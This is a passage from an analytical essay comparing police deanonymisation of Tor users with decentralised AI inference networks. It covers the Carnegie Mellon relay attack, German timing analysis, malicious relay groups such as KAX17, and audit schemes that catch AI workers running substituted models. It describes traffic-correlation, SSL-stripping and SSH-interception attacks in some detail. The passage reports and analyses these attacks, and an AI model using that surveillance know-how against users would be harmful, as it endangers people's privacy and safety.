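The order came in the case of Brian Farrell, who was accused of working for the drug market Silk Road 2.0. According to Motherboard, a search warrant in his case mentioned about 78 IP addresses used to visit the market's section for sellers. Farrell's lawyers wanted to know more about the attack and the institute's contacts with the government.

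Judge Richard Jones refused the request in the *Order Denying Motion to Compel*. He treated Farrell's IP address as public information and concluded that further details of the method were not material to the defence. He reasoned that Tor users must give their IP addresses to the strangers who run relays, so collecting an address this way was not a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

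A guard relay always learns the user's IP address, but the institute's relays also altered traffic to find out where the user was going. The judge's reasoning applies better to the address than to the connection between the address and the destination.

#### Operation Onymous

In November 2014, four months after the Tor Project removed the relays, police in the United States and Europe seized Silk Road 2.0 and many other sites and arrested 17 people. The US Department of Justice's *More Than 400 .Onion Addresses, Including Dozens of 'Dark Market' Sites* describes action against more than 400 addresses with the help of about 16 other countries, but Motherboard counted only about 27 separate sites.

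Europol declined at the time to explain how police had found the servers. Tippe and Tippe link the whole operation to the Carnegie Mellon attack, and the timing is consistent with that. But the court record establishes only that the attack exposed particular users, including Farrell. Some servers may have had configuration mistakes like Playpen's.

#### Was there a million-dollar payment?

In November 2015, before the court order became public, the Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million to attack onion services and then searching the data for people to charge. Dingledine told WIRED that the figure came from "friends in the security community". The FBI called the accusation "inaccurate" but would not say which part was wrong.

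Carnegie Mellon denied it. In the part of its statement quoted by WIRED, the university says it complies with lawful subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance." WIRED reads the statement more broadly, as a denial that any government body directly paid for the Tor research. That broader denial is hard to reconcile with the court's later finding that the Department of Defense funded the research.

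No public evidence supports the claim that the FBI made a payment, and Motherboard called it unsubstantiated even after the court confirmed much of the rest of the story. The Tor Project had a stronger point when it asked how the FBI knew what to request. When Motherboard asked the same question, the FBI referred it back to Carnegie Mellon, which had nothing to add. If officials had discussed the attack with the researchers beforehand, the subpoena would look more like a way to avoid applying for a warrant than a request for existing records.

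### The German timing analysis

Between 2019 and 2021, German police searched for the people behind Boystown, a child abuse site on Tor, using a method that required no flaw in Tor's software. One suspect used Ricochet, a chat program in which each user is reachable through an onion service. He received a long prison sentence in late 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users*.

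The public learned of the method in September 2024 from the German television programmes Panorama and STRG_F. The police files remain unpublished. heise online's *Boystown investigations* reconstructs how the method probably worked:

1. Investigators chatted with the suspect on Ricochet, so they knew exactly when they sent each message and how large it was.
2. They watched several hundred relays for data of about the same size arriving at the same moment. heise online assumes that the police rented fast servers and ran the relays themselves.
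3. The suspect's program often changed the relays on its path, and eventually it placed a watched relay directly next to his guard. That relay could see the guard's IP address.
4. Police somehow knew that his internet provider was O2, a brand of Telefónica. They asked Telefónica which of its customers were connected to that guard.

The result would have been only a short list of households, so investigators needed other evidence to establish which person ran the site.

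A Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica to take this last step for up to three months, and it succeeded within days. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reviewed some of the documents for the journalists and argues on marx.wtf that German law provides no basis for monitoring every customer who connects to a given server. Telefónica says it had to comply. The company reportedly deleted the data of uninvolved customers at once and did not pass it to police. Marx asks how it could have known who was uninvolved before anyone had identified the suspect.

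#### Would today's software resist it?

The Tor Project first responded in an email to relay operators, *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services* (Fernandes, 2024). It said that it had received no documents, could not verify the attack, and had learned nothing to indicate that anyone had attacked Tor Browser. Two days later, it suggested that the suspect had been vulnerable because he used an outdated version of Ricochet. According to Gizmodo's *Tor Network Denies Report That ‘Anonymity Is Completely Canceled’*, the Tor Project said that defences against such attacks had been available since 2018. Matthew Wright, a cybersecurity professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gizmodo that he largely agreed.

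The defences, called vanguards, make a program reuse a small set of relays in the positions after the guard, so an investigator can't simply wait for the program to choose a watched relay. The full version slows connections and must run as a separate program. A Tor developer wrote on the Tor Project's forum that it was not meant for ordinary users. The Tor Project built a lighter version into its software in 2021 and 2022, when it became clear that such attacks might be more practical than it had thought.

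This timetable weakens the argument about outdated software. The attacks took place before mid-2021, but Blueprint for Free Speech, which maintains the successor program Ricochet-Refresh, added the built-in protection in June 2022. Most people therefore could not have had it, however carefully they updated. In its *Statement from Ricochet-Refresh regarding recent stories in German media*, the organization acknowledges that it cannot be sure the protection would have stopped the police, because it has not seen the details either.

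The documents describe four successful measures, not all of which involved Ricochet. Kohrt (2024), who summarised the broadcaster's press release for relay operators, writes that police twice found the guard of a Ricochet user and twice found the relay that connected a suspect to Tor. According to Marx's notes, the last two measures involved ordinary onion services using the current type of address.

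Vanguards should make the method slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown publicly that they would defeat police who can watch hundreds of relays for months. The underlying problem is that Tor relays pass data on almost immediately. They could hide the timing pattern by delaying messages or adding dummy traffic, but this would slow Tor for everyone.

#### Who is at risk?

In *Dark web* (Linow and Muno, 2024), Marx said he saw no evidence of danger to people who only visit ordinary websites with Tor Browser. Daniel Mossbrucker, one of the journalists who broke the story, also considered the browser very secure. He was more worried about newspapers' services for anonymous tips, which have little traffic until a source uploads a large file, making that source's data easier to follow. Mossbrucker recommends using a VPN as well as Tor so that the guard receives the VPN's address instead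 of the source's, although the source then has to trust the VPN company.

Police elsewhere may have used a similar method. US court files mention tips from British police about IP addresses that had visited abuse sites on Tor. In one case, the prosecution said it did not know how the British had obtained the addresses. marx.wtf's *Operation Liberty Lane* quotes a court filing about American officials' 2018 emails, which mention "guard research" and a project called "good listener". An anonymous Reddit user claims that this project unmasked thousands of people.

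The Tor Project calls this speculation. The emails do suggest that US agencies were studying guards, but not that they identified thousands of users. Courts have done little to help defendants find out more, and a foreign tip can be enough to begin a search. UNC School of Government's *Case Summaries* (2025) describes a case where an FBI agent obtained a warrant to search a man's home after a trusted foreign agency reported that his IP address had visited an abuse site. If the agency doesn't reveal how it unmasked the address, neither the defendant nor the Tor Project can examine the method.

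### The cost to everyone else

The Carnegie Mellon attack did the most harm to uninvolved people, because it recorded lookups of onion services regardless of what the services were for. It also endangered users needlessly. The relays sent the names of services in a form that any other guard could read, when they could have sent random numbers that only the researchers could interpret. A government that had recorded the traffic and later broke its encryption could also learn who had looked up which services. The Tor Project objected that it had seen no sign of a warrant or an ethics review, and pointed out that researchers can test such attacks on a simulated network.

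Playpen's malware was much narrower, since it targeted people who logged in to a site for sharing abuse images. But the FBI had to keep that site open, so its users could go on exchanging images while agents collected their addresses. In an earlier, broader operation in 2013, the FBI took over Freedom Hosting, a company that hosted onion services, and planted malware to identify their users. The malware's targets included mail accounts as well as abuse sites, according to Tippe and Tippe.

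Keeping these methods secret can also leave other users at risk. The Tor Project spent months trying to get information from the Carnegie Mellon researchers, who had planned a conference talk about their work and then cancelled it. The project found the attack with the help of a few hints, but until then anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. The Playpen malware exploited a flaw in Firefox, the browser that Tor Browser is built from. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, asked a court in 2016 to make the government disclose the flaw. The request failed, and hundreds of millions of ordinary Firefox users may have been exposed to the same risk.

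The loss of trust is harder to measure, but Marx offers an example. After reading about the suspected British and American operation, he wondered whether he should still recommend onion services to journalists and whistleblowers. He first wanted to know whether Iran or China could do the same. A secret method is worse than a published one for someone in his position, because he can't tell whom it threatens.

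Some technical methods can be justified despite these drawbacks. There is a strong case for letting police unmask the visitors to one abuse site under a warrant that a defence lawyer can challenge. It is much harder to justify recording everyone who looks up any onion service and deciding afterwards who is a suspect.

### What could an investigator use on an AI network?

#### Accounts and logs

The closest precedent involves a centralized service. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. A Homeland Security agent was chatting undercover with the suspected administrator of several child abuse sites on Tor when the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts. The agent then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over the account's details and conversations.

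Even in this case, ordinary police work seems to have been enough to identify the suspect. He had told the agent about his years in Germany and his family's military background, and these details helped investigators identify him without OpenAI's data. The prompts were unrelated to his alleged crimes and mattered only because one company could search its records for them and find the account.

On an AI network, police would have to serve the warrant on the gateway, and its usefulness would depend on what the gateway keeps. AI Horde may hold both prompts and IP addresses, so police might learn a good deal from it even about someone who used the anonymous key. Venice, which normally stores no prompts, could identify a known customer but might not be able to tell who sent a particular prompt. Chutes could not supply prompts that a customer had encrypted end to end.

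Investigators could also identify offenders through the signed receipts in Lin and Zhang's design. If a suspect pasted an answer into a chat with an undercover agent, the agent could compute the answer's fingerprint and ask the gateway for the matching receipt.

When one service resells another, police have to trace a request back one step at a time. If a prompt went from SayGM to Chutes and then to a worker, the worker's owner can identify only Chutes as the sender, and Chutes may know only that the request came from SayGM. Each step can require a separate legal demand, perhaps in a different country, and police can't trace the request past the first company that kept no records.

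#### Payments

Tor is free, so police can trace payments only when a user buys something, whereas every customer of a paid AI network leaves a payment record. Antseed's buyers have a wallet instead of a named account, but if they bought their cryptocurrency from an exchange that checks identities, police can ask the exchange who owns the wallet. This approach worked against Welcome to Video, a child abuse site on Tor. Police seized its server and, in both of the cases that Tippe and Tippe examined, identified the defendants through cryptocurrency payments.

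Buying computing is usually lawful, so police can use a payment as evidence only if they can connect it to a particular request. AI Horde has no payments to trace.

#### A worker run by the police

Police could also join a network as an operator and read the prompts that arrive. This would tell them more than most Tor relay operators could learn with similar resources. Suppose police run 2% of the workers and the gateway assigns jobs at random. A user who sends 100 requests has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of avoiding every police worker, so police would see at least one prompt from about 87% of such users.

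Police would usually still need the gateway's records to find out who sent a prompt, unless the user revealed their identity in it. They might not need those records on Antseed, where buyers connect directly to providers. On Petals, police would first have to reconstruct the prompt. If a network requires TEEs, police would first have to break the hardware's protection, which would look much more like a search.

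No court appears to have ruled on a police-run AI worker. The nearest case concerns Freenet, a network that spreads files over its users' computers to give them some anonymity. Police used a modified version of Freenet's software to log requests, and traced some for abuse files to Eric Robert Johnson. In 2026, a federal appeals court decided that Johnson had voluntarily exposed his IP address to other users, according to Lexipol, a company that trains police. Courthouse News reported that his lawyer had objected that police were "broadly surveilling Freenet over a period of years".

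Prosecutors could make the same argument about an AI network, since anyone who sends a prompt to a stranger's computer takes the risk that the stranger is a police officer. But a prompt can reveal an illness, a legal problem or a confession, which is far more than an IP address reveals. The Freenet tool also looked for requests for known abuse files, and prosecutors cited a 2020 study in which at least 30% of Freenet's requests were for such material. Police who ran a worker node on a general AI network would mostly read the prompts of people who had done nothing wrong. A court might be more sympathetic to those users if the network had promised them privacy.

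Police running a worker would also face a problem that relay operators don't have. If a user requests abuse images from a police-run worker, producing them would create illegal material, but refusing every such request might warn users away. Logging the request and returning an error is probably the best option.

#### Identity checks for people who rent computers

Some proposals would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued for such checks on customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models. That threshold would exempt almost everyone who only asks a model questions.

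The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, which in practice means checking all customers to find out which ones are foreign. They would also have to report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department drew on a 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers and a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

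The proposal covers services that let customers run software they choose. This includes renting a machine on Akash and perhaps publishing one's own model on Chutes. It probably excludes querying a ready-made model, because the network has already chosen the software. A person who rents a machine to run an unfiltered model would have to show identification, but the people who use that model would not.

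It is also unclear who would check customers' identities on an open market. A person with one graphics card would struggle to verify passports, and customers would have good reason not to send them to a stranger. A company that runs a gateway could check identities once for all its workers, but it would then hold a list linking real names to accounts, and possibly to prompts. That list would attract both thieves and police. Journalists and abuse survivors who wanted privacy would be more likely to give up than criminals, who could use stolen documents.

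Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer appears in none of these records. Police would have to find that person through what they do with the output, such as sending a threat, selling images or boasting to an undercover agent.

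## Who keeps bad nodes out?

The Carnegie Mellon relays were part of Tor for five months before the Tor Project removed them. Anyone can add a relay to Tor or a worker to many AI networks, so these networks need ways to find machines that cheat or attack users. On Tor, staff and volunteers look for harmful relays, and the directory authorities vote to exclude them. AI networks rely more on automatic checks, which mostly test whether a worker ran the model the customer ordered.

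### How Tor removes a relay

A case begins with a report from a user or volunteer, or with a scan. To scan an exit relay, someone sends traffic through it to a server they control and checks whether anything changed on the way. Winter, Köwer and colleagues built two early scanners for *Spoiled Onions*, one for exits that stole passwords and one for exits that tampered with connections. The Tor Project now uses exitmap, which anyone can download with some of its tests. The team that looks for bad relays keeps other tests private, which makes it harder for attackers to prepare.

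The Tor Project treats mistakes differently from attacks. If an exit is badly configured, the project's Network Health team tries to contact the operator. If that fails, the exit may get a "BadExit" flag. It then stays in the network, but users' programs avoid leaving Tor through it. The Tor Project's *Assigning flags in a vote* describes another flag, "MiddleOnly", which limits a suspect relay to the middle position. Operators of relays that spy on or alter traffic get no warning before removal.

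Tor Project staff can propose removing a relay, but the removal takes effect only if a majority of the directory authorities agree. Georg Koppen of the Tor Project, writing as gk (2022), explains in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* that this is deliberate. According to the Tor Project's *How to deal with bad relays*, seven of the nine voting authorities typically apply the team's proposals, while the other two apply no such rules. A relay needs five votes to stay on the list, so removing one requires five authorities to refuse it. If three of the usual seven disagreed with a proposal, the relay would stay.

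### KAX17

Excluding a relay is fairly easy once the authorities know it is bad. For years they failed to recognise a group of relays later named KAX17, which an unknown party had run since at least 2017. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* reports that the group had more than 900 relays at its peak, across more than 50 hosting and network providers. At one point, a Tor user had a 16% chance of connecting through a KAX17 guard, a 35% chance of using one of its middle relays and up to a 5% chance of using one of its exits.

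Operators with several relays are supposed to declare them as a family, because Tor's software never uses two relays from one family in the same connection. KAX17 did not declare its relays as a family, so users' programs could choose more than one of them for the same connection. Someone who controls both the guard and the exit can match the timing of the traffic and work out who is visiting which site.

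A user keeps the same guard for a long time but changes exits often. If KAX17's guard and exit shares peaked at the same time, a user with a KAX17 guard would have had a 5% chance of getting a KAX17 exit on each new path. Over 50 paths, that user would have had about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting a KAX17 exit at least once. Nobody has shown that KAX17 used its relays this way, and its purpose is still unknown. Its large share of middle relays could also have helped it locate onion services.

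A researcher who goes by nusenu noticed the pattern in 2019 and began reporting KAX17's relays in 2020. The Tor Project removed the group's exit relays that October, but several hundred of its other relays stayed on the network until 8 November 2021. By then the group had operated for at least four years. The owner of an email address connected to its early relays had also argued on a Tor mailing list against removing relays of this kind.

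The Tor Project had seen a clue in December 2020, when staff noticed that dozens of relays joined at midnight on the first day of each month and then slowly disappeared. They suspected a bug in Tor's own software. Koppen's post blames the long delay on weak monitoring tools, a lack of trust between the people involved and, above all, too few resources. The Tor Project had set up the Network Health team shortly before the pandemic, then laid off a third of its staff in April 2020 and moved the team's members to other work.

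### Exits that altered traffic

A month after those layoffs, the Tor Project found a group of exits stealing from people who used cryptocurrency exchanges. The attack worked on visitors who typed an exchange's address without "https". Normally the exchange would redirect them to its encrypted site. The exit blocked the redirect and opened its own encrypted connection to the exchange, while its connection to the visitor stayed unencrypted. The exchange saw nothing unusual, and the attacker could read or change whatever passed between the visitor and the exchange.

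According to the Tor Project's security advisory, the first group of exits had about 23% of Tor's exit capacity. After that group was removed in May 2020, a replacement group reached about 19% before the authorities removed it in June. The dates in *Mixing Up The Tor Network* (2020) show that some malicious groups lasted only 19 days and another lasted 86, from 21 March to 15 June.

The authorities had not removed all of the attacker's relays. In August an operator asked on a Tor mailing list why the attacking relays were still online. Someone on Tor's side replied that they had been removed in mid-June and that the team knew of no relays attacking users at the time. In the same discussion, *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)*, nusenu estimated that the attacker still held more than 10% of exit capacity. Nusenu seems to have been right. *Over 25% Of Tor Exit Relays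 Spied On Users' Dark Web Activities* (The Hacker News, 2021) reports that the same attacker's share passed 27% in early February 2021 and averaged more than 14% over 12 months. In the first week of May, the attacker tried to add over 1,000 more exits.

Better scanning helped, and a change to Tor Browser would also make malicious exits less profitable to run. From version 11.5, planned for later in 2022, the browser would accept only encrypted web connections by default. The attack depends on an unencrypted first request, so the change would leave fewer potential victims.

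### Impostors and hijacked relays

Two large attacks in 2025 and 2026 ended much faster. On 20 November 2025, somebody added about 900 relays whose names resembled those of established operators such as DFRI and prsv.ch. Some also used contact details stolen from other operators. By the next evening the relays had disappeared from the public list. Roger Dingledine explained that they were still running, but that enough directory authorities were rejecting them to keep them off the list. None of the relays was an exit, and the attacker's purpose is unknown.

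nusenu (2025), in *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20*, urged operators to set up verified IDs. An operator publishes a list of relays on their own website, and a program checks that each relay using the operator's name is on it. An impostor can copy the name but cannot edit the website. A failed check doesn't prove that a relay is fake, though. The check failed for all 30 relays of the group Digitalcourage, apparently because their settings pointed to a different web address from the one the program expected.

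Verified IDs would not have prevented the next attack, because the relays belonged to real operators. On 2 October 2026, a researcher who publishes as kaba tried to log in to a server through Tor using SSH, a standard tool for controlling remote computers, and got a warning that the server's identity key had changed. KABA.CX's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) describes how kaba then used exitmap to connect from one server to another through each of Tor's roughly 3,000 exits. The first server checked the second's identity key, and the second checked whether the connection had come from the expected exit.

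The test found 333 hijacked exits that sent SSH traffic through the same 12 machines. Only about a dozen of these exits were showing a false key at the time, so checking keys alone would have missed most of them. If a user ignored the warning about the false key and typed a password, the attackers could steal it, watch the session and try to install a back door on the user's server.

Kaba reported the exits that Friday evening. On Sunday the Network Health team alerted operators, and the authorities marked the relays as bad exits. By Monday none of the hijacked relays remained on the public list. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (2026) puts the hijacked relays' peak share at 7.46% of exit capacity. That figure is based on 377 relays, run by 59 operators, with exit policies that had changed to match the attacker's. A matching policy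 does not prove that someone broke into a relay, so a few of the 377 may not have been hijacked.

The response took days, but according to kaba the attackers had been inside the servers since August. Traffic scans could not detect a compromised relay that was still behaving normally. Removing the relays also reduced Tor's capacity, and its number of exits had not recovered by 20 October.

The authorities can also exclude relays for running old software. In *Security Release 0.4.9.12*, James (2026) forwarded a September notice that the authorities would stop accepting relays that publish an outdated type of key. Operators had to upgrade to stay in the network.

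### Depending on a few people

An open network cannot easily do without someone to keep bad nodes out. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) cites the computer scientist John Douceur's argument that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority. A newcomer can invent any number of identities, and other members have no reliable way to count the people behind them. Tor gives this role to nine voting authorities, whose addresses are built into its software.

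These authorities may remove relays that nobody has caught doing anything wrong. In November 2021 they rejected roughly 600 non-exit relays, almost certainly including those of KAX17. Koppen told operators that there was no evidence of an attack, but that relays in the middle position could carry one out. When asked what the relays had done to deserve rejection, Koppen (2021) said in *Recent rejection of relays* that he could not give details because attackers might learn from them.

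Another operator objected that the Tor Project was taking control of the network, which might make it an "online platform" under European law. Koppen answered that a majority of the directory authorities, not the Tor Project, had rejected the relays. This limits the Tor Project's power, since most of the people who run the authorities do not work for it. But the authorities act on the team's recommendations, and the team discusses cases on a private mailing list, so an honest operator who lost a relay might never learn why. The secrecy is reasonable during an investigation but harder to justify permanently. The Tor Project does publish the identifiers of relays it has caught in attacks, so outsiders can check some of its decisions.

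The system also depends on the authorities being available. *The HSDir Population Was Still About 37% Below Its June Plateau* (2026) reports that only seven votes counted for most of 9 to 20 July 2026. A relay still needs five votes when two authorities are missing, so three refusals can exclude it instead of the usual five.

Some proposals would make Tor less dependent on catching each attacker. In 2020 the Tor Project considered limiting the combined influence of all relays whose operators it didn't know, perhaps to a quarter or half of the network. CyberScoop reported that Nusenu suggested verifying the physical address of any new operator with more than 0.5% of guard or exit capacity. An attacker could avoid that check by posing as many small operators, but reaching 23% of exit capacity would take at least 46 identities.

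Neither proposal would protect users if someone broke into a trusted operator's servers. According to nothingtohide.nl, prsv.ch's relays held 10.81% of Tor's guard weight in October 2026, about two thirds of KAX17's peak share. Anyone who gained control of those servers would gain that share and benefit from prsv.ch's good reputation.

### How AI networks check workers

People who run dishonest Tor relays usually want to spy on users or steal from them. The simplest way for someone running an AI worker to cheat is to use a smaller, cheaper model than the one requested, and most checks are designed to prevent this.

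#### Scoring and comparing answers

On Bittensor, validators score the workers' answers, and the network pays workers according to the combined scores. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the amount of Bittensor's currency committed to it. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) calls this method "fundamentally subjective". It also lets a wealthy participant buy influence over the scores, whereas the operator of a Tor directory authority cannot buy a second vote.

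Jimenez and colleagues propose rerunning jobs instead. Their design checks every job from a new worker and lets workers with a good record answer customers immediately. A prototype excluded dishonest workers within two rounds and promoted honest ones within five. But the design assumes that every honest machine produces exactly the same output. Lin and Zhang warn that two honest runs may produce different outputs if the machines use different hardware or batch requests differently.

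*Trust, But Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that does not require identical answers. It was designed for Gaia, a network in which groups of workers promise to run the same model. Validators ask every worker in a group the same question, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flag any worker whose answers are far from the rest. In a test, three models each answered 20 questions 25 times. On average, answers from different models were more than 20 times as far apart as repeated answers from one model. The method fails if most of the group cheats in the same way, and the test did not include workers trying to evade detection.

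#### Checks on Chutes

Chutes tests the machine as well as the answers. Its validator can require a worker at any time to read a randomly chosen part of the model's files and return a digital fingerprint of it. A worker that has swapped the model for a cheaper one will return the wrong fingerprint. Since a worker could keep the correct files on disk while running something else, Chutes also attaches a proof to each token, tying the token to the exact version of the model.

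Another test makes the graphics card run a series of large calculations. The time they take and the way they use memory show whether the owner has exaggerated the card's speed or capacity. On machines with a TEE, the validator also checks the processor's signed report.

A worker that fails any of the validator's checks, or does not respond, is removed from the network immediately. This is faster than a vote by Tor's authorities, but one company makes the decision, using some software whose code it keeps secret. An honest owner whose internet connection drops during a check could be removed without anyone outside the company reviewing the case.

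#### Random audits

Lin and Zhang try to make cheating unprofitable with as few checks as possible. A worker delivers its answer before it can know whether the job will be audited, because the network publishes the random number that selects jobs for audit only after it has logged the receipt. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the company running the network cannot secretly exempt a worker it favors.

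Let g be what the worker gains by cheating on a job, p the probability of an audit and d the probability that an audit detects the cheating. A worker caught cheating loses any deposit it paid, B, and all the earnings the network is still holding, E. The expected loss is therefore p × d × (B + E), and cheating does not pay if:

**p × d × (B + E) ≥ g**

Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day at one cent each, pays no deposit and waits seven days for its money. After the first week, the network always holds $140 of the worker's earnings. If honest work is profitable, the electricity saved by cheating must be worth less than the job's price, so one cent is a cautious value for g. With a detection rate of 0.9, the rule becomes p × 0.9 × $140 ≥ $0.01. The network needs to audit about one job in 12,600, or 0.16 jobs a day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, which gives 0.32 audits a day, or roughly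 one every three days.

A worker needs the same number of audits per day however many jobs it does. If it does ten times as many jobs, it has ten times as much money at stake, so each job needs only a tenth of the audit probability. The number of audits depends on the detection rate and the length of the payment hold. With a 90% detection rate and a seven-day hold, it is 2 ÷ (0.9 × 7) ≈ 0.32 per day.

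New workers have little to lose, so the network audits them much more often. A worker doing 2,000 jobs a day would face about 21 audits before building up a full week's pay. A cheat who returned under a new name would have to go through them again. Tor has no equivalent barrier because its relays earn nothing the network could withhold.

#### The limit on false accusations

Audits can also punish honest workers. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest worker with probability f, the worker's expected loss per job is p × f × E. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, the worker loses a fraction f ÷ d of their income if g equals the price of the job. Lin and Zhang assume that honest owners would tolerate losing 1%, so with a detection rate of 0.9, audits can wrongly accuse at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. A longer payment hold doesn't help, because it raises the cost of each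 false accusation by the same factor as it reduces the number of audits.

This limit leaves out the safety factor. With twice as many audits, honest workers face twice as many false accusations, so the limit falls to 0.45%. At that rate, an honest worker would lose a week's pay about once every 700 days. Appeals could reduce the loss, but only if somebody reviews them before the payment hold ends.

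The detection rate of 0.9 is only an example and has not been measured. Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet and got identical answers to identical requests where they expected to. But the same type of graphics card was reported for every request, and the sample was too small to estimate how often an audit would accuse an honest worker. The rule also assumes that auditors don't conspire with workers and that the network pays what it owes. BeeNet's operator currently runs the audits itself, so workers have to trust the operator much as Tor's users trust the directory authorities.

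### When a worker refuses a request

A worker that writes an extortion threat with the correct model would pass every one of these checks. They establish that the customer got the right computation, and reveal nothing about whether the request was lawful. They can even penalise an operator who refuses requests to prevent abuse. The likely effect depends on who or what refuses:

| What happens | If an auditor reruns the job | If validators compare workers |
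|---|---|---|
| The model itself declines | The rerun should decline too, so the worker passes | The worker passes if the others run the same model |
| The worker's own filter replaces the answer | The answers differ, so the worker looks dishonest | The worker may stand out from the group |
| The worker returns an error instead of an answer | There is no completed job to audit, and the worker earns nothing | The error may count against the worker |

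The problem in the last column arises only if a validator's test question triggers the refusal. Gaia's validators use questions supplied by whoever runs the group, which are unlikely to include requests for anything illegal, so a filter that blocks only such requests might never affect a worker's record. A broader filter that rejects questions about medicine or computer security could get an honest worker suspended.

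On Chutes, an operator who added a filter would fail the validator's software checks. These checks protect customers from secret changes, but they also mean that only Chutes or whoever published the model there can add a filter.

AI workers could declare in advance which requests they will refuse, as Tor exits do in their exit policies, and the gateway could send those requests elsewhere. When a refusal depends on the wording of a request, the worker could return a signed refusal instead of an answer and receive no payment. Lin and Zhang's design already includes a record for jobs that end without an answer, but it has no rule on whether a worker may refuse a request that its operator considers illegal.

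A network could also make the filter part of the job. Lin and Zhang's audit rules specify the exact model, software and settings an auditor must use. If they also specified a filter, the auditor would run the same filter as the node and normally get the same refusal. Results could still differ between machines in borderline cases, so the network would have to count those differences when measuring false accusations.

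A filter that checks only finished images would put the auditor at risk too, because rerunning a request for a child abuse image would create the image again on the auditor's machine.

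## Are the people who maintain the software responsible for its misuse?

Maintainers, who write a network's software or run its shared services, rarely see what a particular user is doing. But they decide what the network can block and whether anyone can remove a user. Their responsibility for misuse depends on what they know, what they could stop, whether they profit from it and whether they encourage it. By that standard, the Tor Project bears little responsibility for crimes committed through ordinary browsing and somewhat more for what happens on onion services. A company that runs an AI gateway usually bears more than the Tor Project, because it can cut off one customer without harming the others.

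### Would criminals manage without Tor?

In February 2005, Aaron Cannon, a newcomer to a Tor mailing list, asked whether Tor's good uses outweighed the bad ones. He wanted to donate bandwidth but worried about helping someone do wrong. A reply in *questions of morality* (2005) quoted the developers' standard answer, which begins, "Criminals can already do bad things."

People willing to break the law have options besides Tor. The Tor Project's examples are stealing a phone, using it and throwing it in a ditch, or taking over computers in Korea or Brazil and launching attacks from there. People who obey the law don't have these options, so they would lose the most if Tor became weaker.

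The Tor Project's answer to *Doesn't Tor enable criminals to do bad things?* is now less combative. The organisation condemns criminal use of its software but maintains that criminal intent lies with people, not their tools. It thinks taking Tor away would be unlikely to stop criminals because they have enough other options. It adds that Tor helps protect people from stalkers and that police use it in investigations.

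This argument works well for skilled attackers, who may already control thousands of infected computers. It works less well for someone who buys drugs or looks at abuse images but would never break into a computer. It is also weaker for onion services than for browsing, because a stolen phone can't replace an onion service that keeps a forum online for years.

Some offenders would move to other anonymous networks. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2022 analysis that found such material on 12% of 7,161 Freenet sites. But that doesn't show that every offender would move, and even a partial reduction could spare some victims.

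Maintainers of AI networks can make the same argument, though it is stronger for image models, which many people can run at home, than for the largest language models.

### Disagreement inside Tor

*Tor* (Collier, 2024), a history of the network, describes engineers, relay operators and activists with different ideas of what Tor is for. Collier's earlier study, *Infrastructural power*, explains how each group thinks about crime. For that study, he interviewed 26 people, including nine developers and eight relay operators, and read more than 16 years of mailing-list discussions and design documents. He had approached 62 people, and most of those he interviewed were in Europe or the United States, so other views may be missing. He warns that the three outlooks are simplified types and that one person can hold more than one.

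The engineers see Tor as a way to take power from governments and companies that can watch or censor the internet. They think some criminal use of it is unavoidable. Many support targeted police work, but they don't want programmers to build surveillance into software, because they think accountable public institutions should deal with social problems. To improve Tor's reputation in the long term, they want to build it into so many other programs that using it becomes ordinary. One developer likened Tor's reputation to that of web encryption in about 2001, when people asked anyone who used it what they were trying to hide.

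Most of the relay operators Collier interviewed thought of Tor as a neutral tool, and one compared it to a knife that can cut an apple or kill a man. They also believed that if they judged traffic, they could lose the legal protection given to carriers. One operator wanted to block networks of hijacked computers but thought European law forbade it. Operators are less neutral in practice, because Tor's default exit policy already refuses mail and some file sharing.

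The activists became more influential after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013. They present Tor as part of the struggle for human rights and are more willing to condemn harmful uses. They also believe that Tor's reputation affects who uses it, so they promote it to journalists and campaigners. Some have doubts about onion services. One core contributor told Collier that technical people accept the harm these services cause "because it's technically so neat", and doubted that the benefits justified that harm in the world as it is.

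The activists' position makes it harder for maintainers to disclaim responsibility for misuse. If they take credit for helping the journalists they designed Tor for, they can't disclaim all responsibility for misuse they could foresee. They can avoid this problem by arguing that Tor is a neutral tool, but then they can't take credit for helping the journalists either.

Tor's maintainers cannot moderate its users because they designed the network to prevent this, partly on principle and partly, Collier writes, to keep themselves and the operators from becoming targets. A maintainer who says "we can't stop this" may be telling the truth about the present but leaving out that earlier design decision, which needs its own justification.

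Tor's justification is that any power to identify or censor users would endanger people with good reasons for privacy. The benefits of this protection are harder to measure than the harms, because a drug death or an abused child usually leaves a record and a dissident whom the police never find does not. Collier writes that privacy problems rarely turn into specific instances of harm. Wang (2025), reviewing Collier's book, objects that losing private communication often causes immediate harm under authoritarian governments. The objection is persuasive, and it means that a tally of known crimes will make Tor look worse than it is.

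### How much of Tor's use is illicit?

#### Counting sites

In *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) reject the idea that encryption tools are politically neutral. They want designers to consider how people use such tools instead of following what they call "an ideology of technical purity". A member of a Tor mailing list summarised their position as supporting anonymous browsing but opposing onion services.

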